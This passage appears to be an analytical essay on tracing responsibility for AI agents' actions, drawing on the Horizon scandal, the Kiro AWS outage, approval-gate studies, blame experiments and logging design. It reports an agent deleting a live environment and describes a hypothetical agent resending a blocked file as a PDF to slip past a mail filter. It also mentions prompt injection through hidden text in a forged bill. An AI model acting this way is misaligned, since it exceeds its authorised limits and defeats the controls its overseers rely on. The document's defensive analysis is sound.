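The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when an organisation trusts account records that implicate the wrong people. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run many of its branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster repay it. It also brought prosecutions for theft, fraud and false accounting. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, and the Post Office had brought most of those cases.

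Entries in a branch's accounts carried the ID of a user at that branch, and for years the Post Office denied that anyone elsewhere could alter them. If that had been true, only someone in the branch could have caused a shortfall, by theft or by mistake.

Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team in the early 2000s, testified for them that the team had changed branch data remotely. A Fujitsu manager disputed parts of his account but later accepted much of it.

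*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Some entries they inserted looked as though the branch had made them. The records of Fujitsu's own access were much less detailed than the records of the branches. Until 2015, the log of its most powerful accounts recorded when staff logged on and off, but not what they did in between.

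A system can act under a person's name without anyone intending it. In 2013 Helen Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office, investigated a disputed transaction at the branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The Post Office's data showed that a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment had been reversed under the subpostmaster's user ID, but he denied reversing it. Further data from Fujitsu showed that the Horizon system had reversed the payment automatically while recovering from a fault. Rose warned colleagues that people could misread the same kind of data in prosecutions.

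The possibility of remote access weakened the case against all the subpostmasters, because an entry that someone else could have written under your name is poor evidence that you wrote it. This was true even though bugs probably caused far more of the false shortfalls than remote access did, and the judgment does not establish how often Fujitsu's changes cost a particular subpostmaster money. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), the claimants' barristers, draw the lesson in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that parties need a realistic case and carefully considered evidence. With account records, that means finding out who else could have used the account before treating an entry as proof.

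The subpostmasters would also have struggled to find this out. Each could see what had happened at their own counter, but Fujitsu held the evidence of its access. Nadia would be in a similar position if the agent used her login. She'd need the wrapper's records to show that she hadn't made the payment, and she probably can't open them.

The public inquiry under Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found a real possibility that thirteen people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them. It also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". So the people who knew or should have known about the problem were mostly not the ones the records identified.

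### Kiro and the misconfigured role

An account's permissions also matter. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. In the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the set-up the system was running in.

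Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. The fault was in a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that a badly configured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with someone typing commands by hand. It called the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said that no customer had inquired about it. It had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Amazon also said that the Financial Times's report of a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools was entirely false.

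Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which somebody's mistake had made broader than expected. Inherited permissions are dangerous because the agent doesn't also get the operator's knowledge of how to use them safely. An engineer may hold a powerful role for years and do no harm because she knows which commands not to run.

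Amazon's reply is correct but incomplete. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, but the role it had only made the deletion possible. An engineer with the same role might well have looked for another fix before deleting a live system, so the agent's choice was probably a cause too. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling AI's involvement a "coincidence", which is hard to accept if the Financial Times's sources are right about what Kiro did.

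"User error" also leaves open which user. At least four people or groups had some control:

- The engineer who ran Kiro could have kept it away from the live system. If the role was broader than expected, though, the engineer may not have known what Kiro could reach.
- Whoever configured the role had direct control over what anyone using it could delete, and seems the likeliest target of Amazon's phrase.
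- The managers responsible for Cost Explorer could have required a second person before anyone, human or agent, got access to production. The company did require this afterwards.
- The team that built Kiro could presumably have stopped it from inheriting its operator's full permissions.

When a software company blames user error, it usually means that a customer made a mistake. Here, everyone on the list presumably worked for Amazon, which was the developer, deployer and cloud provider. Amazon may have excellent reasons for not naming an engineer in public. But the term "user error" draws attention away from the managers and Kiro's builders, who, on the published facts, had the most control over whether one mistake in a role's permissions could take down a service.

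### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions

Few organisations seem able to trace their agents' actions reliably to a person. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Only 28% said their organisation could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" across all its environments. A trail that ends at `finance-bot` counts as tracing an action to a system, so the share that can trace every action to a person is at most 28%. Only 21% kept a live register of their agents, and 44% used or planned to use fixed API keys.

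In the organisation's second survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of 228 respondents could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives the fullest breakdown of how the agents log in:

| How agents appear when they act | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An identity for an application or workload | 52% |
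| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The figures add up to 174% because many organisations use several arrangements, so a company among the 36% can also have other agents running under an employee's name. Nearly three quarters of respondents also said agents often receive more access than they need.

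These numbers deserve some caution because companies that sell identity software paid for the surveys and helped write the questions (Strata for the first, Aembit for the second). The respondents were also judging their own organisations, and nobody tested whether they could trace an action. The 28% could easily be too high, since people may believe a trail exists but find it hard to follow after an incident.

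### What AWS now offers

*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that AWS has released a preview that lets each agent or other program have its own identity. AWS compares the program's running environment with a template and, if they match, issues a credential that soon expires. One type of credential lasts at most an hour. Another lasts twelve hours by default, which an administrator can shorten to one hour. Credentials like these reduce the need to leave a permanent key in a file where an agent could find it.

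The preview does not by itself narrow an agent's permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) warns that an agent running under a broad role can still do everything that role allows, even if it has its own identity. If Kiro had had its own identity but the same role, the log would have been clearer, but the environment would still have been lost. AWS says it aims to give an agent no more access than the person it works for. That would stop the intern from paying bills through the purchasing agent, but it would not have helped with Kiro, because the operator's own access was too broad. An agent usually needs much less access than its user has. Albertson's *Agents at the center* (2026) quotes a better rule, which Neha Rungta of AWS gave at the company's December conference: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions."

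Agents on an employee's laptop are harder to tell apart from the employee, because they tend to use the employee's login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to separate an engineer's actions from those of the engineer's agent in AWS's logs. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex attach a session number to the tools they launch. A login server can put that number in the token it issues, and a recently launched AWS feature records it in the log. An investigator could then trace a missing file to the session in which an agent deleted it.

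Steele assumes that agents don't hide what they are, which he thinks is generally true. But an engineer who deletes something by mistake could set the same label by hand and blame the agent. Steele therefore treats it as a separate problem to give the login server verifiable proof that an agent was acting. An unverified label is probably good enough for ordinary mistakes, but it isn't for a case where someone may go to prison.

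### What separate accounts cost, and what they leave out

Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, says these controls add milliseconds of delay per token. That figure leaves out the time people spend deciding what each agent may do and revisiting the decision when its job changes. A firm with 200 agents that spent half an hour on each every three months would spend 400 hours a year. A third of the respondents in the Aembit survey did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, so many organisations are probably not doing this work.

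A small firm could reasonably keep its harmless agents on a shared account and give separate accounts to those that can make payments, delete data or send messages. An agent's permissions matter more to this choice than its apparent job. The shared account must have no dangerous permissions, because any agent on it could use them.

Kolhe's stronger argument is that evidence can be lost. Investigators can interview a human employee six months after an incident, but an agent may start, act and shut down within minutes. If nobody gave it an identity or recorded its actions while it ran, investigators can't recover that evidence afterward.

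Even the best entry in the table, `purchasing-agent FOR nadia`, shows whose authority the agent used but not whose idea the payment was. Nadia never mentioned the fake supplier. A forged bill might contain hidden text instructing the agent to pay it at once, an attack known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. The token would be genuine and the log would still name Nadia, though the fraudster had in effect given the order.

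Recording Nadia's name can therefore make things worse for her. An investigator has to look for the person who gave the task when the account is shared, but a delegation token already names her, and a manager in a hurry may blame her without looking further. The company should treat her as the first person to ask, not as the culprit. She may know something useful (perhaps she noticed something odd in the bill), and the entry with her name also clears the other thirty-nine employees who use the agent.

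However the accounts are arranged, the engineer won't appear in the payment log, because the engineer set the agent's permissions long before the payment. To trace that decision, an investigator needs a record of changes to the agent's permissions, showing who made each change and why. This works only if engineers make such changes from their own accounts. If they all log in as `admin`, the record won't show which of them made a change, even if each agent has its own account.

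## Placing approval gates so that an approval means something

The log of the forged payment includes the approver's name whichever account the purchasing agent uses. An approval gate always records that a person let an action through, but it gives that person a real chance to stop the action only if they can judge it.

After the Kiro outage, Amazon added safeguards that included mandatory peer review, which is a kind of approval gate. Whether it would be fair to blame the reviewer for a later outage depends on what the reviewer sees and how many requests they get.

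### Five kinds of gate

The pump company could place an approval gate in front of its purchasing agent in at least five ways. Marta is the treasurer, Lewis is her deputy, and Ines owns the agent.

| Gate | How it works | What the record shows | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Marta approves every payment | Her yes beside each payment | She gets more requests than she can read |
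| A plan | Marta approves a list of what the agent intends to do | Her yes to the list | The agent meets something the list did not cover |
| Two people | Marta and Lewis must both approve | Two names | Each relies on the other, or both make the same mistake |
| By exception | The agent asks Marta only about unusual payments | Her yes to those, and for the rest the rule that let them through | The rule treats a dangerous payment as routine |
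| A checking program | A second program allows or blocks each payment | The program's decision | The program misjudges what people have authorised |

The company's existing $10,000 rule is a crude form of approval by exception, because size is the only thing it treats as unusual.

Approving a plan is much less work for Marta. If the plan is "pay these forty invoices and add any missing suppliers", she can strike out the second half before the agent starts. But the agent writes the plan before it has opened every bill, so the plan may not mention the forged one. Her approval then means something only if the wrapper stops the agent when it tries to do anything outside the plan. If the wrapper lets the agent carry on, the approved plan is good evidence in Marta's favour, because it shows she never agreed to a new supplier.

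With approval by exception, a request from the agent signals something unusual, so Marta has a reason to look. Responsibility for the payments she never sees moves to Ines, who wrote the rule.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

The most direct evidence on how well people perform at these gates comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a program would check commands in the user's place by default on several subscription plans, and described the tests behind the decision.

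Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the checking program stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The program did equally well at any point in the session.

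Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous commands over some months. If each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, the study's rates give these results:

| Who checks | Average number stopped | Chance of stopping all ten | Chance of stopping none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at the study's average rate | 1.4 | About 2 in a billion | 23% |
| A person who has already answered 50 prompts | 0.5 | Practically zero | 60% |
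| The checking program | 8.9 | 31% | Practically zero |

So the program is far better than the testers were, but it would still probably let at least one of the ten through.

Placing a tester behind the program would have helped very little in the study. The program missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them, about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the program's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a tester would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, and the company could have blamed that person for the 110 that both missed.

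There is good reason not to apply the 13.6% to everyone, because the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone in a test environment may sensibly assume that nothing there matters, and has less reason to read the prompt than someone whose own customer database is at stake. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

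Usage data also supports this, though less directly. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. People also often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the same users, as a group, do push back when the question is worth thinking about.

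Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting live data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so this was not an experiment, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Suppose a programmer approves ninety-nine harmless commands and then a hundredth that deletes the customer database. They had a duty to check that command, and the log immediately shows that they approved it. But if something like 95 in 100 people in their position would have approved it too, it is much less clear that they had real control or should have noticed the danger.

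Something many people do can still be a failing, as speeding is. But drivers choose their speed, and the programmer probably did not choose to receive a hundred prompts that all looked alike. Whoever designed the prompts, or decided to give the agent access to the live database, may deserve more of the blame. The programmer's share grows if they could easily have switched to approving plans, or if they kept the agent on the live database for convenience.

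### When a program says yes

A checking program cannot be held accountable for its decisions, so a company that installs one still needs a person to answer for them. Who that should be depends on how the program works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that reads the user's instructions and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's commentary, so the commentary cannot influence its decisions. A quick filter checks each command, and a slower stage with written reasoning reconsiders any that the filter flags. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks the user, which makes auto mode partly a form of approval by exception.

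Before launch, Anthropic tested the program on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work, and it let 17% through. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

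Anthropic writes the program's fixed instructions on how to judge an action, while customers can say which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. If the program lets through a deletion because a customer added a very broad exception, the person to ask is whoever added it, but Anthropic should be asked about anything the program misses that its standard rules plainly forbid. A programmer who only left the default on made few of these decisions.

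The deployer also decides which actions the program may approve. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company that lets the program approve them anyway has been warned of the risk, and its decision will be harder to justify than using the program on test code.

The pump company's allocation table could list the checking program in the "approves" column, with Ines answerable for its decisions. She can foresee that the program will get some payments wrong, so she should not let it approve payments to new suppliers.

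### 711 warnings in one box

Bad approval gates existed long before AI agents. A well-documented recent example comes from Citigroup's London-based securities business, where a trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares on 2 May 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what the trader saw at each step.

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. One field should have exposed the mistake by showing the basket's value, but its price feed was down and the software used a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58,000,000. That was close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader checked only this one.

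A box then appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The hard blocks on the list, which no trader could override, stopped orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The times in the notice imply that the trader dealt with both boxes in 40 seconds at most.

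The warning meant to catch an oversized basket was no help because, with price data missing, it showed only that the system could not find the total. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning was at the bottom of the list.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed something wrong and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

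The Prudential Regulation Authority calls the typing mistake the immediate cause but finds that the firm's controls should have stopped the order. Traders could dismiss the warnings "with ease". A hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk did not get one until eleven days after the incident. The regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in the years before. The Bank of England put the combined penalty from the two regulators at £61.6 million, all of it imposed on the firm.

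The trader was partly to blame. The final box showed one important number, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader could have cancelled. But the box came straight after a list that the software's design practically encouraged people to dismiss. The firm was more to blame, because it had years of notice and another of its offices was already using the remedy. The regulators were judging the firm, so the fines do not settle how much the trader was personally at fault.

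Some actions should be blocked, with no approval gate, because no approver should be able to allow them. The pump company's table already treats changes to a supplier's bank details this way.

### Three approvers at Citibank

Adding more approvers doesn't always prevent careless mistakes. Citibank, another part of the same group, required three people to approve a payment it made in August 2020 on behalf of the cosmetics company Revlon. As Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) describes, the bank was supposed to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring of loans that mostly had three years left to run, but it paid off the loans instead.

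Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in New York explained in a February 2021 judgment how this happened. The bank's software, Flexcube, could handle the restructuring only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to direct the principal, the original sum borrowed, to an internal account to keep it in the bank. One person entered the transaction, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in one field would keep the principal in the bank, but Flexcube required three fields, so the bank sent out almost $900 million.

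These people looked at the transaction and agreed that it was right. They had not clicked through hundreds of warnings, but they shared a misunderstanding, so each extra approval added a name to the record and did little to improve the chance of catching the mistake. Flexcube displayed a last warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. Since $7.8 million was supposed to leave, the same warning would have been true of the correct payment.

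It is hard to expect someone checking a screen to notice an effect it does not display, though the three people arguably should have known, since the bank's instructions listed all three fields. A line stating that $900 million was about to leave the bank would probably have stopped any of them.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they were entitled to it. An appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022, and Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records that Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December. The courts were deciding who owned the money, and did not have to divide the blame among the three approvers.

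Two-person approval works better when the second person asks a different question or uses different evidence. For example, Wei might check that a supplier exists, while Marta decides whether the company owes the money. If they both looked at the same summary written by the agent, a convincing forgery would probably fool both.

### Whom onlookers blame

Colleagues, a jury or the public may judge an approver, and they may not think about approval gates the way a philosopher or accident investigator would. Several experiments from 2026 tested how people divide blame between a person and a machine.

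*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract, reports two experiments with 780 people in total. Participants read about a hospital AI system that wrongly gives a patient low priority, after which the patient dies. In one version, a nurse must authorise each of the system's decisions. In another, the nurse can intervene but does not have to approve anything. In a third, the nurse has no part once the system is running. Participants held the nurse far less responsible in the third version than in the other two. They held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two, although people who study oversight put great weight on the difference between approving decisions and being able to intervene.

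The second experiment also varied how well the hospital had designed the system, including whether anyone understood its limits. When the design was bad, participants held the IT staff and the hospital's board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the people higher up are also held responsible. Proving that an approval gate was badly designed may therefore lead people to hold others responsible as well, without clearing the approver.

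People also seem to hold a person more responsible for a mistake when their teammate was an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Each described a mistake by a two-member bank lending team, such as discriminating against applicants, without indicating which member had caused it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that human themselves. The explanation that best fit the data was that people see an AI as having less freedom to choose.

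That pattern can reverse when the machine clearly chose what to do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user who asks an AI to make money and an AI that hacks bank accounts. There were about fifty participants for each version. These were their average ratings of blame, again out of 100:

| What the user specified | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
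|---|---|---|
| The goal and the method (hacking) | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Only the goal (making money) | 49.7 | 73.7 |

Someone who approves an exact command looks more like the user in Carro and Lagnado's study who specified hacking, while someone who approves a broad goal looks more like the user who did not. If onlookers agree, they will blame someone more for approving every action than for approving a general plan, even though people read individual prompts less carefully. This is only a guess, because the study did not test approvals.

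Blame assigned to an AI shifts to others, because a court cannot make software pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

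In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. Part of this is arithmetic, since the remaining shares must still add up to 100%. After allowing for that, jurors still assigned extra fault to the user or victim in 27% of cases. One juror originally gave 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror lowered the company's share to 30% and raised both the user's and the victim's.

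The study suggests that a deployer cannot count on outsiders to assign the machine's share of the blame to the company. It does not show how a jury would judge Marta, because nobody in these four cases was an approver inside the deploying company.

How responsible approvers feel is a separate matter. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, but for some participants an AI had disabled all but four, two or one of them. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but having two, four or six made no significant difference.

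An ordinary approval box resembles the version with one action, because the approver can accept or refuse the agent's proposal but cannot choose something better. Such approvers might feel that the decision was never really theirs, while onlookers like those in the nurse experiment still hold them responsible. This mismatch is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments involved different tasks. The people with one action also made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine emergencies. A design can therefore improve results while reducing the overseer's part in them, and anyone assigning blame should take that into account.

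### What a gate needs

An approval can justify blaming the approver only if they had few enough requests to consider each one, full information, time, the power to refuse and a place to record a reason. Most of these cost money, and a company that wants to save money should probably use fewer gates rather than worse ones.

Approvers should receive only as many requests as they have time to check properly. If Marta can spare half an hour a day and a proper check takes five minutes, she can handle six requests a day. If the agent proposes sixty payments a day, the company has to handle the other fifty-four differently. It could let a program approve bills that match an existing order and go to an existing supplier's usual bank account. If more than six requests a day still reach Marta, the company needs another approver or a slower agent.

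An approval request should include the facts that would change the decision, such as the agent having added the supplier that morning. It should also state what will happen after a yes, including the total amount and whether anyone can reverse it. Citigroup's warning about the basket's total and Citibank's last warning both lacked the most important number. Marta should see the original documents as well as the agent's summary, because if a forged bill has misled the agent, its summary will be confident and wrong. Anthropic hides the agent's commentary from its checking program for the same reason.

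Whether an approver has time to review a payment depends partly on workload and partly on what happens when nobody answers. If payments go ahead after an hour of silence, a request that arrives while Marta is at lunch can be treated as approved before she has seen it. The agent should wait for her answer, and the company should accept that some suppliers will be paid a day late.

An approver's power to refuse is real only if a refusal stops the action and the agent does not then look for another route to the same result. Refusing also has to be safe for the approver. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable if the doctors had rejected an AI's recommendation. An approver who expects the same treatment has a selfish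 reason to say yes, even when they suspect that the agent is wrong. A manager can weaken this reason by never punishing a refusal that turns out to have been unnecessary.

Finally, the approver should record a reason specific to the case, such as "phoned the supplier on the number in last year's contract". This takes perhaps twenty seconds. The record protects an approver who checked carefully but was deceived by an excellent forgery, and makes it fairer to blame one who falsely claimed to have phoned. People who get sixty requests a day will paste in "ok", so the record is useful only if there are few requests. It isn't worth the trouble for small reversible payments.

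If one of these conditions is missing, the approver may still deserve some blame, as the Citigroup trader did. But before deciding how much, the investigator should find out who left the condition out.

### Whether a weak gate is better than none

Someone might object that this is too much to ask, since even a poor gate does some good. People are more careful when they know their names will be in the log, and a dishonest employee may hesitate to submit a false bill if somebody might read it. The testers also stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

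This is partly right, especially about dishonesty. A thief does not know which bills Marta will read, so even occasional checks carry some risk for him. Working with an AI may also make people more conscientious, since participants in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues accepted more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. But they were reacting to an imagined mistake that had already happened, and nobody measured whether they would have taken more care beforehand. The testers in Anthropic's study knew that someone was evaluating them, and most still approved the dangerous command.

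Weak gates also create risks. Ines may give the agent broader permissions because "a person approves everything", which leaves the company less safe than it would be with narrow permissions and no approver. People who tire of prompts also find ways around them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point either turned off all permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can delete files.

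So a company with nothing better should keep its weak gate but set the agent's permissions as if the gate were not there. After an incident, it should treat the approver's click as a reason to ask what they saw, how long they had and how many requests came before that one.

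## Choosing what to log and in how much detail

An investigator can learn what an approver saw only if someone decided, perhaps months earlier, to record it. Programmers often set up logs to help them fix bugs, so the logs tend to cover error messages better than who knew what.

### What a log can contain

The pump company could record seven kinds of information about its purchasing agent.

| What to record | What it helps an investigator judge |
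|---|---|
| The request, word for word | Whether the employee asked for the harmful act |
| The instructions in force, including standing rules from the developer and the owner | Whether the agent broke a rule, or nobody had given it one |
| Each tool call, with its arguments (such as payee and amount) and its result | What the agent actually did |
| Blocked attempts and retries | Whether the agent got round a control |
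| Each approval, with a copy of the approver's screen | What the approver could have noticed |
| Changes to permissions and settings, with who made them and why | Which earlier decision made the act possible |
| Versions of the model, wrapper and tools | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |

A log can easily omit an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard from September 2026 requires a log to name the action an agent requested, but not its arguments. A company could follow the draft exactly and still not know where its agent had sent a file.

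An agent can keep its name while its model and configuration change, so Kurtz and Krawiecka would put an identifier tied to the model version and configuration in every log entry. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) says an auditor should be able to determine, for every action, which rules applied, where the software checked them, what the result was and what happened next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes furthest, asking developers to record even the plans an agent rejected and how the documents it retrieved influenced its decisions.

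### One email, logged three ways

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that gets a changed version of its email through after a policy check blocks the original. A similar case at the pump company shows how much the level of detail matters.

Nadia asks the purchasing agent to get a new price for a valve from Halden Castings, one of the company's suppliers. The agent attaches a spreadsheet of every supplier's prices to its email, and a mail filter blocks the email. The agent then converts the spreadsheet to a PDF, which the filter does not check. Wei approves the second email, and Halden learns what its competitors charge.

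The thinnest useful log has one line:

```
10 Mar 09:14 purchasing-agent FOR nadia SEND_EMAIL approved_by=wei
```

A medium log adds Nadia's request, the recipient and the file:

```
10 Mar 09:12 nadia REQUEST "Ask Halden for a new price on valve 338"
10 Mar 09:14 purchasing-agent FOR nadia SEND_EMAIL
             to=sales@halden.example file=request.pdf
             fingerprint=41c9... approved_by=wei
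```

The fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the code, so an investigator who has a copy of the PDF can confirm that it is the one the agent sent.

A full log also covers the days before:

```
02 Mar 16:40 sofia CHANGED mail-filter "skip PDFs" asked_by=ines
06 Mar 11:05 priya OPENED alert "blocked file resent as PDF"
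10 Mar 09:12 nadia REQUEST "Ask Halden for a new price on valve 338"
10 Mar 09:13 purchasing-agent SEND_EMAIL file=prices.xlsx
10 Mar 09:13 mail-filter BLOCKED "other suppliers' prices"
10 Mar 09:13 purchasing-agent CONVERT prices.xlsx TO request.pdf
10 Mar 09:14 wei SHOWN recipient, subject, file name
10 Mar 09:14 wei APPROVED
10 Mar 09:14 purchasing-agent FOR nadia SEND_EMAIL
             to=sales@halden.example file=request.pdf
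             fingerprint=41c9...
```

Here is how the four people look in each log:

| Person | Thin log | Medium log | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, author of the request | Under suspicion | Cleared, because she asked for one price | Cleared |
| Wei, the approver | Under suspicion | Looks careless | Largely cleared, because his screen showed neither the prices nor the block |
| Sofia, the engineer | Absent | Absent | Has to explain the change to the filter, as does Ines |
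| Priya, the supervisor | Absent | Absent | Open to blame, because she had notice and left the agent running |

The medium log is better for Nadia than the thin one, but worse for Wei. It shows that a file of confidential prices left the company with his approval, and most readers would assume he could see what was in it. So more detail doesn't always make a log fairer. A company that can add only a few extra fields should probably start with what the approver's screen showed and what the agent had already tried.

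Logging the blocked attempt also shows that the agent got round a control, when it would otherwise seem to have picked the wrong file. An investigator will then want to know who decided that a blocked agent could try again without anyone telling the approver.

Even the full log leaves many questions unanswered. It shows that Priya opened the alert, but she may have had thirty others that morning. Ines may have had a good reason to ask for the change, for instance if the filter was blocking hundreds of genuine orders. And as Zhao stresses, no record can show what an approver understood.

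### Five conditions for an auditable agent

Nian and colleagues turn the contents of a good log into five conditions, each with its own measures.

| Condition | Question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record; amount of activity missing |
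| Policy checkability | Can anyone tell whether the agent complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a breach and its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Level of protection against tampering; time needed to verify it |

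One measure of action recoverability detects missing events, and the other detects missing details about the events that were logged. Suppose that five events on 10 March are relevant: the first attempt, the block, the conversion, the approval and the sending. The thin and medium logs each contain two of them, so both score 40% for coverage. But if reconstructing the sending takes four details (the agent, the time, the recipient and the file), the thin log has only two and the medium log has all four.

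Under this definition, an agent is auditable if it reaches a threshold on the measures of whether the evidence exists and is sufficient. The deployer chooses the thresholds and the paper gives no guidance on how, so a company could pass by setting them low.

The responsibility measure has a more serious weakness because it only follows the chain from the software that acted back to the person who started the task. For the email, that chain runs from the agent through Wei's approval to Nadia, and even the thin log contains all of it. The email would therefore count as fully traced, although Sofia, Ines and Priya do not appear in the thin log. A reviewer who uses the framework should separately check that the company records warnings to supervisors and changes to settings.

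The paper's most useful result is that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company forbids sending supplier prices to outsiders without Marta's approval. Checking this requires knowing whether each email contained prices and who approved it. The company's thin log always includes the approver but never the contents.

The proof is short. To reach a verdict, a checker collects the fields that the rule needs from every entry that might be relevant. If none of those entries contains one of the fields, the checker has to return "undecidable", however many entries there are. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, since it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule.

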